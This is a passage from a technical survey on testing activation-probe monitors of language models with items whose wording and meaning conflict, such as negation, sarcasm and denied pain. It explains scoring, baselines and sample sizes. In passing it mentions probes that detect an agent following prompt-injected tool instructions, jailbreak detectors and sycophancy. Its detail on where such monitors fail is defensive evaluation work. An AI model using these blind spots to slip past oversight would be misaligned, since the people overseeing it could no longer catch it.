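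Negation changed the final token's activation in much the same way across questions. At layer 22, the changes in individual examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Subtracting the mean change from the final token's activation restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so this shared change affects the answer but doesn't account for all of negation's effect.

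A signal that is the same for every question is like the fixed amount n in the vase example. We can use it to tell that the text contains a negation, but not whether the news is now good or bad.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both report that information about "not" first reaches neighbouring words and then, around the middle of the model, the final token. They also find that the model weakens the original answer and strengthens alternatives, and that the activations respond to the negation even when the model's answer is wrong.

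The two accounts differ on what the final token receives. In Zhou and colleagues' account, middle-layer attention delivers a negated concept, such as something solid for "not a gas". In Yoon and colleagues' account, it receives a general negation signal, and later layers promote a default candidate of the right kind, such as "Paris". The prompts may partly explain this difference. "Not a gas" points to solids and liquids, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost any city open, so the model has little to construct. Most items in a polarity test, such as "not broken", are closer to "not a gas" because the negated word has a definite opposite.

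The two groups also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to late attention that overrides a working mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues find that the mechanism itself can be too weak. One attention component in Gemma normally gave more than a third of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". Under negation, this share fell to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when it repeated the original answer. Both explanations could be true, since the groups studied different models and Zhou and colleagues used versions without chat training.

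### Negation in other languages and in BERT

A negation signal is more useful to a monitor if it doesn't depend on the English word "not". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested whether it does in six models, using English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language they took 150 pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation of the plain sentences from the average for the negated ones, at either the verb or the final token. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer while the models translated new sentences.

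Adding the vector inserted a negation into the translation and subtracting it removed one, succeeding 60% to 100% of the time. Random vectors of the same length succeeded at most 8% of the time. The English vector also worked on the other languages, though less reliably in some models. In one case the model had translated a Chinese negative as "unwilling", and subtracting the vector changed this to "want". The effect was strong in the early to middle layers of most models. The search for the best layer covered only 10% to 55% of each model's depth, so it provides little evidence about late layers.

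Nguyen and colleagues also found that a single coordinate can inflate cosine similarity. In Gemma 3-12B, one coordinate accounted for more than 80% of the negation vector's squared length. The average similarity between languages was 0.97 with that coordinate and 0.67 without it, but removing it barely changed the translations. Yoon and colleagues report a similarity of 0.853 in the same model, and part of that may be due to the same coordinate. Their subtraction experiment is better evidence for a shared signal.

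Older evidence comes from BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, trained two small networks on the activations of verbs in BERT-large. The "Negator" turns the activation of "buy" in "Sam will buy a new car" into an approximation of its activation in "Sam will not buy a new car". The "Affirmator" does the reverse. Applying one after the other roughly restores the original activation, but applying the same one twice does not. When Kletz and colleagues applied the Negator to verbs that were already negated, a separate probe still classified 99.9% of them as negated. The Negator therefore pushes activations toward negation instead of reversing their polarity.

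This result may reflect the training more than BERT itself, because the Negator's training inputs were all affirmative verbs. The Negator's output also had a cosine similarity of only 0.79 to its target, while real affirmative and negated activations of the same verb had a similarity of 0.96, so leaving the activation unchanged would have come closer. The more useful finding for a monitor is that negation changes a verb's activation only slightly, yet a probe could detect it with about 96% accuracy. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023) found that the presence of "not" is easier to predict from tokens inside the part of the sentence it negates than from tokens outside it.

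### Rhetorical questions

Sarcasm and other non-literal language often have no marker like "not" to trace. The closest evidence concerns rhetorical questions such as "Who would ever agree with this?", which are phrased as questions but express criticism. Yao, Anand and colleagues trained linear probes to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones in posts from Twitter and Reddit (*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, 2026).

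In the early layers of two large models, difference-of-averages probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.60 to 0.65, whether they used the last token or the mean over all tokens. In deeper layers, these probes reached about 0.8 with the last token, which generally worked better than the mean. Logistic regression probes reached 0.80 to 0.90 with the last token. Averaging over all tokens did not improve their results and made those on Reddit unstable. The posts were not matched pairs, so the probes could have used vocabulary as well as meaning. The study is therefore better evidence about which token to read than about whether the activations contain the non-literal meaning.

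Probes trained on one site still reached 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but their top-ranked examples differed from those of probes trained on the target site. Yao and colleagues compared the top fifth of each ranking. Often, less than 20% of the examples on either list were on both, compared with about 11% for two random lists. On Reddit posts, the Reddit probe ranked long arguments highly, while the Twitter probe ranked short, abrupt questions highly and gave its second-highest score to a post that annotators had labelled as genuinely seeking information. There may be no single direction for rhetorical questions, and a monitor that handles one kind of non-literal language may fail on another.

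### Choosing the layer, token and pooling rule

The middle layers of the model are a sensible place to start, but the tester should try several layers from about a third to four fifths of the way through. Ordinary validation data is a poor guide for choosing between them, because an early layer that represents only the words can score well on it. The tester should instead compare layers on items that cover all four combinations of wording and meaning, and keep other items aside for the final result. Most of the evidence on negation comes from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so a larger model needs its own search.

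The tester should read the activation at a token after the cue. The last token is the natural first choice, but not always the best one. In the experiments on negated prompts, the model had to produce an answer at the final token, so the relevant information had to be there. The last token of a long message may be a full stop, where the model mainly needs to predict how the next sentence begins. This could be one reason why McKenzie and colleagues got poor results from the last token while Yao and colleagues got good ones. A tester can make the model prepare an answer at the last token by adding a question such as "Is this good news?" after the text, then read the activation at the end of the question. This takes some extra computation.

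Maximum pooling over all tokens is risky when a harmless text can begin with alarming words, but it helps in long texts, where a mean can dilute one harmful sentence. A possible compromise is to take the maximum over only the last token of each sentence, which comes after the cues in that sentence. If a monitor fails only on items where the cue follows the polar word, the pooling rule is the likely cause. If it also fails when the cue comes first, the cause is more likely to be the layer or the probe itself.

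## Scoring a monitor on inverted items

The tester runs the monitor once on every item and saves both the pooled score and the final label. The average scores in the cells of the two-by-two table then show how much the monitor's score depends on the words and how much it depends on the meaning.

### Separating the influence of words from that of meaning

Let w be an item's word polarity and m its meaning polarity, each +1 for good and −1 for bad. (Earlier, w stood for the probe's direction.) A simple model of the score s is

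s = a·w + b·m + noise

where a measures the influence of the words and b that of the meaning. Most monitors also add a constant, which shifts every score equally.

Ordinary data can hardly separate a from b, because w and m are nearly always equal in it. When they are equal, the score is a + b for good texts and −(a + b) for bad ones. A probe that responds only to words (a = 1.9, b = 0) and one that responds only to meaning (a = 0, b = 1.9) therefore both give good texts 1.9 and bad texts −1.9. They differ only on inversions, where the score is a − b or b − a. If 5% of ordinary texts are inversions, a tester needs ten times as many ordinary texts as balanced test items to estimate a − b equally well.

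With all four cells, the calculation is easy. The mean scores in this table are invented.

| | Good words (w = +1) | Bad words (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good meaning (m = +1) | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Bad meaning (m = −1) | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The good-word cells average 1.3 and the bad-word cells −1.1. Moving from bad words to good ones adds 2a, so a is half the difference, or 1.2. The good-meaning cells average 0.8 and the bad-meaning cells −0.6, so b is 0.7. The constant is 0.1, the mean of all four cells. This probe responds about 1.7 times as strongly to words as to meaning.

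The tester should also check whether the effect of meaning depends on the word, which is called an interaction. Here there is none, because a good meaning adds 1.4 to the score with either kind of word. An interaction can show that a probe merely reacts to "not". In the earlier vase example, "intact" added 2 to the score, "broken" subtracted 2 and "not" subtracted 3. A good meaning therefore raises the score by 3 when the word is "intact" and lowers it by 3 when the word is "broken". These two effects average to zero, so b is zero.

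### Ranking pairs and applying a threshold

Pair ranking is the share of matched pairs in which the member that should score higher does, with a tie counting as half. It is most informative when both members contain the same polar word. In the example, the text with the good meaning has a higher mean score than the text with the bad meaning, both when the word is good (2.0 against 0.6) and when it is bad (−0.4 against −1.8). Without noise, the probe would therefore rank every same-word pair correctly. If each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would rank 84% of these pairs correctly.

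A monitor in use applies one threshold to all texts, though. If it labels a text good when the score is above zero, it labels the texts at 0.6 good and the texts at −0.4 bad. It gets both inverted cells wrong, so it does no better on inversions than a word counter.

The tester should therefore also report the error at the monitor's unchanged threshold, averaging the error rates for the two labels. Across the four cells, this error is 50%. A further measure is the error after refitting the threshold without changing the probe. The tester picks the best threshold on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest, repeating this until each pair has been tested once. Both members of a pair must stay on the same side of the split. In the example, even the best threshold gets one cell in four wrong, so the error is 25%. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) applies all three measures to matched harmful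 and harmless requests.

Pair ranking shows whether meaning affects the score when the words stay the same, which requires only that b is above zero. The error at the unchanged threshold shows how often the monitor would currently misclassify such texts. The refitted error shows whether moving the threshold would be enough to correct those errors. A single threshold can classify all four cells correctly only if b is larger than |a|.

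Sometimes a new threshold is enough. Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 1.0, but every test item scores 2 points higher than the training texts did, perhaps because the items are shorter. The cell means are then 3.3 and 2.7 for good meanings and 1.3 and 0.7 for bad ones. The old threshold of zero labels every cell good, while a threshold of 2 classifies every cell correctly.

AUROC alone can mislead because it depends heavily on the mix of items. These are the results for the probe with a = 1.2 and b = 0.7, again ignoring noise:

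| Test items | AUROC | Error at a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts, 5% of them inversions | 0.998 | 5% |
| All four cells in equal numbers | 0.75 | 50% |
| Inversions only | 0 | 100% |

A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss every positive case at a particular threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would follow an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC was calculated over individual attempts, whereas a case covered up to ten attempts and an alarm on any harmless one counted as a false alarm.

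Gao also found that the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. Training a different probe to do well at low false-positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate, detection rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% false-positive rate detected less than before, so it doesn't show that such training generally helps.

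### Intervals and results by type

Members of a matched pair share a topic and most of their words, so their scores are not independent. Testers usually account for this with a bootstrap over pairs. The tester draws whole pairs at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If several pairs come from one template, the tester should draw whole templates instead.

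If the probe ranks every pair correctly, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, which greatly understates the uncertainty. The exact Clopper–Pearson formula avoids this problem for simple proportions, such as the share of pairs ranked correctly. It gives a 95% interval of 91% to 100% for 40 of 40 pairs correct, and 76% to 97% for 36 of 40. Forty pairs per type of inversion are therefore enough to detect a gross failure but not to compare two good monitors.

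Results for negation, sarcasm, domain-reversed terms and euphemism should appear separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) provide an example from another task. They trained probes to predict from a user's query whether answering it requires outside information, whether it requires computation, and whether it requires changing something, such as making a booking. They then wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and asks how many the report lists. The title suggests a live stock check, but the answer is already in the query.

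The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right about the misleading property in 79% of these queries. Accuracy was 97% when the wording was misleading about changes, 73% for outside information and 67% for computation. A classifier based on word counts got 79% of the queries about changes right, so their wording was probably not very misleading, which makes the probe's 97% weaker evidence than it seems.

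### How many items a 1% false-positive rate needs

A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1% would produce no false alarms on 50 harmless items about 61% of the time, and so would many worse monitors some of the time. In general, a monitor with false-positive rate r has a chance of (1 − r)^n of producing no false alarms on n independent items. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, a tester who sees no false alarms needs at least

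n = log 0.05 / log(1 − r)

items. This comes to 59 for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. A clean result on 50 items shows only that the rate is below about 6%. Gao uses the same formula for the number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold, and declined to set one for a benchmark that had only 23.

Even a test with 299 inverted items measures only the false-positive rate on inversions. The overall false-positive rate in use also depends on how common such texts are. If they make up 2% of harmless traffic and the monitor flags half of them, they alone add one percentage point to the overall rate. The tester also can't assume that a threshold set on one collection of harmless texts will produce the same rate on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of this problem in detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), because curated prompts can differ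 a lot from what real users write.

The rate also depends on what counts as one alarm. If a flag on any message raises an alarm for the whole conversation, a 5% rate per message becomes about 40% per ten-message conversation, assuming the errors are independent.

### Lexical baselines

A lexical baseline shows how well the words alone predict the labels. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words and short word sequences, weighted toward those found in few texts. A tester should train the baseline on part of the test set to find leftover clues, and should also train it on the monitor's training data and apply it to the inversions. If the words in the inversions point the wrong way, the baseline trained this way should usually misclassify them.

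Choo and colleagues trained their text baselines on the same 1,600 queries as their probes. They counted a query as correct only if all three predictions were right. On ordinary queries, the text baselines scored 83% to 86%, and the probes for four models scored 92% to 95%. On the misleading queries, the baselines fell to 36% to 39% and the probes to 58% to 62%. The probes evidently use some information that these baselines lack, but misleading wording probably affects them too. The misleading queries had no congruent versions, so some of the drop could be due to those queries being harder in other ways.

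A baseline can also do badly just because it has too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. The baseline should have at least as much training data as the probe. With enough data, TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks but did worse on sentiment, where negation and sarcasm matter more.

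A high lexical baseline shows that a classifier could get the labels right by using words, not that the probe does so. The probe with a = 0 and b = 1.9 uses no word polarity, yet a lexical baseline could match it perfectly on purely congruent data. A low baseline is more informative, because a probe can't get its accuracy from words that don't predict the labels. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is a typical unclear case. Its probes detected responses that tell users what they want to hear, and for Gemma 3 12B a TF-IDF classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of their AUROC. The probes may rely partly on wording, but the comparison can't show whether they do.

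### Words and directions in "From Stories to Features"

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this question, *From Stories to Features*. They had two language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthfulness and lying. Matched stories share their premise, characters and genre. For each pair of opposites, they subtracted the average activation on one side's stories from the average on the other's to get a direction.

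They then tested how well words alone could tell the two sides apart, using 200 English stories per side and a TF-IDF version of the same subtraction. The median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.986, and 92% of the pairs were above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words such as "the" barely changed the median. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.50, so the method does not inflate the result. The vocabulary differed even though the plots were matched, with "sorry" appearing in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. Truthfulness and lying were harder to separate, with an AUROC of 0.834.

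To test whether the directions depended on distinctive words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place", and recomputed the directions in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 to the originals, and the other two had similarities of 0.91 and 0.78. When they replaced 60 other words, all ten similarities were about 0.98 or above.

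In this small sample of ten pairs, the lexical baseline did not predict how much a direction depended on its most distinctive words, which supports the point about high baselines. With function words removed, three pairs had a lexical AUROC of 1.00, and their directions kept similarities of 0.94 to 0.96. A pair about self-preservation also had a similarity of 0.96, with a lexical AUROC of only 0.62. The direction that changed most belonged to a pair with a lexical AUROC of 0.94.

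Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that most of these directions capture the concept and not just its typical vocabulary. The evidence is only moderate. The masking left hundreds of other words in place, including less frequent synonyms, and a direction that depends on many words would change little when it loses 60 of them. Running the lexical baseline on the masked stories would be a useful further check. A similarity of 0.94 is also less close than it sounds, since the directions for two different concepts, warmth and empathy, have a similarity of 0.943 in the same model.

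They also correlated each token's score with the polarity of the current word and of the preceding words. The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 in the first layers to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22. The scores in the middle layers therefore reflect context, but a running count of good and bad words would also correlate with the preceding words. None of these tests used inverted items, whose words and meaning point opposite ways.

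### Probes on the embedding layer and with shuffled labels

A model's embedding layer turns each token into a vector before attention has moved any information between tokens. A probe on the average of these vectors can use which words a text contains but not how they combine. If the monitor does no better on inversions than this probe, it gains nothing from the layers between the embedding layer and the layer it reads.

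*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe that tells ten emotions apart with several controls. The probe, on layer 11, reached 63.6% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A TF-IDF baseline reached 54.6%, a probe on the embedding layer reached 54.5%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%. So words alone could account for most of the layer 11 probe's accuracy above chance.

Shuffling all the labels tests for mistakes such as using the same texts for training and testing, but it doesn't show how easily a probe can memorise words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control.

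They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on an older language model called ELMo. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task but also 92.8% on the control, so its high score is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

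*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same control label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on the control depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

A more recent variant suits inversions better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for the possibility that its probes could score well just by working out an activation's position. It shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position predicted the labels as well as before but nothing else did. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC. For a polarity test, the tester would shuffle the labels among items with the same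 polar word. If "intact" is good news in 60% of the training items, it would still be good news in 60% after shuffling, but those items would be chosen at random. A probe trained on the real labels should do clearly better on held-out items than one trained on the shuffled labels.

### The pain and pleasure study

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, show how a control can go wrong. They gave Gemma 2 9B a game in which it chose a number to win points, and the prompt said one choice would also bring it pain or pleasure. Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 from the first two layers on. A bag-of-words control using counts of words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.259, but they reversed its ranking and reported 0.741.

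That baseline is surprisingly low, because the prompts contain the word "pain" or "pleasure" and a word-based classifier fitted to them should separate them perfectly. When a fitted classifier ranks most pairs the wrong way round, there is usually a problem in the data split or the code, and reversing the ranking hides that problem. The gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is therefore poor evidence that the probes found anything beyond the words.

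The probes' perfect score is also weak evidence, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored them on the same prompts. The prompts covered only 18 intensities of each feeling, while an activation in this model has thousands of coordinates, so a linear probe could separate almost any assignment of labels perfectly, including a shuffled one. Bianco and Shiller warn that differences in wording could explain the early separation, and they don't claim that the probes generalise. A better test would use prompts such as "the pain stops" and "the pleasure stops", in which the feeling named is bad but the outcome is good, or the reverse.

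### New words, meaningless markers and text classifiers

Another control is to keep some polar words out of the training data. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can't memorise a label for a word it wasn't trained on, so its accuracy on such words must come from something more general. The probe could still be relying on word polarity. "Flawless" and "intact" probably have similar activations, and a probe trained on one may treat the other as a good word without using the context. Held-out words are therefore most useful in inversions, where a probe that only detects good words gives the wrong answer.

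To check whether a probe reacts to negation or just to an extra word, the tester can replace "not" with a nonsense word, as in "The vase is blick intact". If "not" lowers the score by 1.5 and "blick" lowers it by 1.2, most of the change may be unrelated to negation. A nonsense word might disturb the model in ways that "not" does not, so the tester should also try a real word that doesn't change the polarity, as in "The vase is now intact". For deception monitors, a similar control is to remove text that reveals the label.

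Finally, the tester should run a good text classifier, such as a language model told to label each text, on the same items. If the classifier also fails, the items may be unclear or too hard. If it succeeds where the monitor fails, the text contains enough information and the problem is in the monitored model, the layer or the probe. The accuracy of the monitored model's own answers is not a reliable upper limit on the monitor's accuracy. Choo and colleagues asked four models to classify the ordinary queries, and the models got 54% to 69% right, well below the probes.

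If a monitor also beats the text classifier, that doesn't prove that the activations contain information absent from the text. Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal classifier with the whole input could do at least as well as any probe. Beating the classifier shows only that the probe extracts the answer better than that particular classifier. The argument doesn't apply when the classifier has only part of the input, or when the label depends on which of two models produced the text, as in the hidden-goal experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

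## Results for sentiment and emotion probes

Few tests of sentiment probes include texts whose words and meaning conflict, and those that do mostly concern negation and sarcasm.

### The sentiment direction and negated words

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used toy film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the blanks with two positive words or two negative words. They computed a direction from the activations at the adjectives in five ways, including a difference of averages and logistic regression. All five methods found roughly the same direction in GPT-2's first layer, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 between them.

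The words and meaning of every toy review had the same sentiment, so the direction might have detected only positive and negative words. To test this, Tigges and colleagues took 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", and compared the score at the negated word in layers 1 and 10. Words such as "fail" and "doubt" began as negative and became positive after a few layers. The score changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they computed the direction. The median size of the reversal ranged from 44% to 107%, which is probably the size of the new score relative to the old one. With most methods, then, the negated word's new score had the correct sign but was weaker than the old one.

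A fixed amount added for "not" could push "fail" towards positive, but it would push "like" the same way, which would be wrong for "I don't like you", also in the sample text. If the 27 examples include several such positive words, the highest flip rates mean that the model combined the negation with the word, as a correct score requires. The evidence is still thin because a word's score can drift between layers for reasons unrelated to negation. Comparing "You never fail" with "You always fail" at the same layer would be a better test. The scores are also for single words, whereas a monitor has to score the whole text.

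The models also collected information about sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues found that the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on real film reviews when they removed the sentiment direction from all activations, and 36% when they removed it only at commas. This supports having a monitor read activations at the punctuation that ends a clause or sentence, which comes after any negation in it.

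### What a good benchmark score can hide

Later work found sentiment directions with very little data. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and a neutral state, and had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times. They averaged the activations for each story and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Qwen3-4B, this direction separated positive from negative text without any sentiment labels, with an AUROC of 0.832 on film-review sentences and 0.938 on Yelp reviews.

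These are ordinary reviews, so we can't tell from the scores whether the direction tracks words or meaning. The direction also captures only part of what the model represents. A logistic regression probe on the full activations scored 0.909, and still scored 0.907 after Radwan and colleagues removed the direction and retrained the probe. Asking another small model for the sentiment scored 0.951. Radwan and colleagues mainly compare the direction with a supervised probe that scored 0.837 after training on 5,000 labelled sentences. That comparison is doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports 0.951 for the same kind of probe with the same number of labels.

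In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced part of each layer of Gemma-2-2B with an approximation made of separate features, each active on certain kinds of text. They traced which features contributed to the score of a sentiment probe trained on film reviews. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the text's domain rather than its polarity.

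Such a feature adds about the same amount to the scores of good and bad reviews, so it can't help a probe rank good ones above bad ones. But it could shift every score when the monitor moves from film reviews to another kind of text, which would make the old threshold wrong. If all four cells of an inversion test shift together, a feature like this may be the cause.

Another feature was active on positive superlatives, even in proper names, so a sentence such as "The parcel came from Best Buy" is a useful neutral control for a sentiment monitor. A third feature responded to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion. It leaned negative but wasn't specific to negative reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that their list of features only partly recovers the probe because a review's polarity depends on whole sentences, including negation and metaphor. That may be right, but they didn't test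 it with negated or metaphorical items.

### Injuries without pain

The broadest test on sentences that resemble inversions concerns pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a pain direction in 25 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their 200 main sentences describe either something physically or emotionally painful or a control, such as a threat, a disgusting sight or a harmless bodily sensation. Each ends with "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The direction is the average activation for the painful sentences minus the average for the controls, with the main sources of variation among the controls removed. It separated the two groups on held-out sentences with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00.

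A direction like this might detect injury instead of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore scored 100 sentences that describe an injury but state that it doesn't hurt. On a standardised scale, painful sentences averaged about 0.7 to 0.9, while the painless injuries ranged from about −0.4 to 0.3 across models. In every model, the painless injuries scored below the painful sentences but above all the other controls. Stating that the injury didn't hurt seems to have cancelled most, but not all, of its effect on the score.

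These scores come from the final token. When Tagliabue and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the scores for painless injuries moved closer to those of the other controls. This is surprising, because the average includes tokens that describe the injury before the text denies the pain. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the model has only just read the denial at the final token and may not have fully processed it. The suffix "I feel:" may also explain the result, because the model uses the final activation to predict the next word. The models tended to continue with "nothing", but "pain" was still about 50 times more probable than after an ordinary control sentence. The remaining pain score may reflect that probability. If so, ending a text with a question or an unfinished sentence, which otherwise helps the model prepare an answer, can also make the final activation reflect the word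 that the text denies.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with a much simpler method, static word vectors, and got a similar result. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors in a sentence discards word order, so the average can't represent what a "no" applies to.

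| Source of the scores | AUROC, pain against controls | Score of painless injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 | −0.4 to 0.3 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.87 | −0.38 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.88 | −0.67 |

On this scale, painful sentences average about 0.7 and controls about −0.7. The word vectors separated pain from the controls less well than the language models did, but they scored the painless injuries at least as low as most of the models did. Words such as "numb" or "nothing" probably resemble the vocabulary of the controls more than that of the painful sentences. The language models may have understood that these sentences deny pain, but a probe could give them low scores without that understanding.

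Better test sentences would use the same words in a different order, such as "I feel no pain, only pressure" and "I feel no pressure, only pain". Averaged word vectors give both sentences the same score, so only a method that uses word order can distinguish them.

### The sarcasm triplets in *Emo-H2A*

The best test for sarcasm so far is in *Emo-H2A*. Its main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is tiny by current standards. To find a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is), the researchers took the 50 most pleasant and 50 most unpleasant words that met their criteria in a rated word list. For each group, they averaged the vectors the model uses to score those words as possible next words, then subtracted one average from the other. They projected the final layer's activation onto this direction and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1.

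The 200 triplets come from an existing sarcasm dataset. In each triplet, the sarcastic version quotes a positive remark after a bad event, the sincere version quotes the same remark after a good event, and the literal version quotes a negative remark after the bad event. The drop of 0.19 from the sincere to the sarcastic version is at the last token, and a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. At the main positive word in the remark, such as "well", valence was 0.22 lower in the sarcastic version across the 194 triplets where this comparison was possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 0.20 at the last token and 0.16 at the positive word.

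These results show that the readout responds to the situation, but they don't show that it detects sarcasm. Spillover from the negative words describing the adverse event would lower the measured valence of any remark that follows, even a sincere one.

The way the score works makes spillover more likely. The direction comes from the vectors that score possible next words, so a low valence means roughly that the model gives unpleasant next words a higher probability than pleasant ones. A story that has just described a disaster may well continue with unpleasant words whether or not anyone in it is being sarcastic.

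The missing control is a bad event followed by sincere praise. These invented examples show why it matters:

| Version | Text | Ana's opinion of the nurse | Mood of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The nurse brought Ana tea and a blanket. "Such a kind nurse," said Ana. | good | good |
| Sarcastic | Ana broke her wrist, and the nurse told her to stop crying. "Such a kind nurse," said Ana. | bad | bad |
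| Literal | Ana broke her wrist, and the nurse told her to stop crying. "Such a cruel nurse," said Ana. | bad | bad |
| Missing control | Ana broke her wrist, and the nurse held her hand until she stopped crying. "Such a kind nurse," said Ana. | good | bad |

In the first three rows, the opinion matches the mood of the event, so a scorer that ignored the remark would still label all three texts correctly. Only the last row separates the two explanations. If valence there is as low as in the sarcastic version, spillover can account for the drop. If it is close to the sincere version, the readout follows what Ana means. The tester has to decide in advance that the label refers to Ana's opinion of the nurse, since the text as a whole contains both bad and good news.

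Comparison with the literal version doesn't settle whether the readout reflects the intended meaning of sarcastic remarks. *Emo-H2A* reports that sarcastic and literal texts scored similarly, differing by less than 0.15 in 81.5% of the triplets. They would also score similarly if the event affected the readout more than the remark did. A margin of 0.15 is also wide when the main effect is only 0.19.

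As a quick first check, the researchers could compare the existing texts' scores just before the remark begins, since the method scores every token. If the adverse and favourable versions already differ by about 0.19 at that point, the later drop is weak evidence of anything beyond spillover.

A sarcasm direction may not be specific to sarcasm either. Radwan and colleagues applied their nine-story method to 20 other concepts, including sarcasm, and tested each direction on the others' stories. The sarcasm direction separated the two sides of the other concepts with an average AUROC of 0.89, the highest of the 20. They used whichever sign worked better for each concept, which raises the AUROC, but a direction that works this well on unrelated concepts must respond to more than sarcasm.

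### A test that changes only a number

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) holds the words constant in a different way. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then computed a vector for each emotion from the activations on those stories. To check that these vectors respond to more than surface wording, they used prompts that differ only in a quantity. In one example, a user says they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose increased to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" score just before Claude's reply rose and the "calm" score fell.

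The prompt's wording is no more alarming at a lethal dose than at a safe one, so counting good and bad words would give the same result for both. The activations must therefore reflect what the number means in this setting, or at least that it is large. Scenarios where a larger number is good news can separate these two possibilities. The test is not a full inversion because the message has no strongly positive wording, but a tester could easily add some, as in "I feel great! I just took 30 of these tablets."

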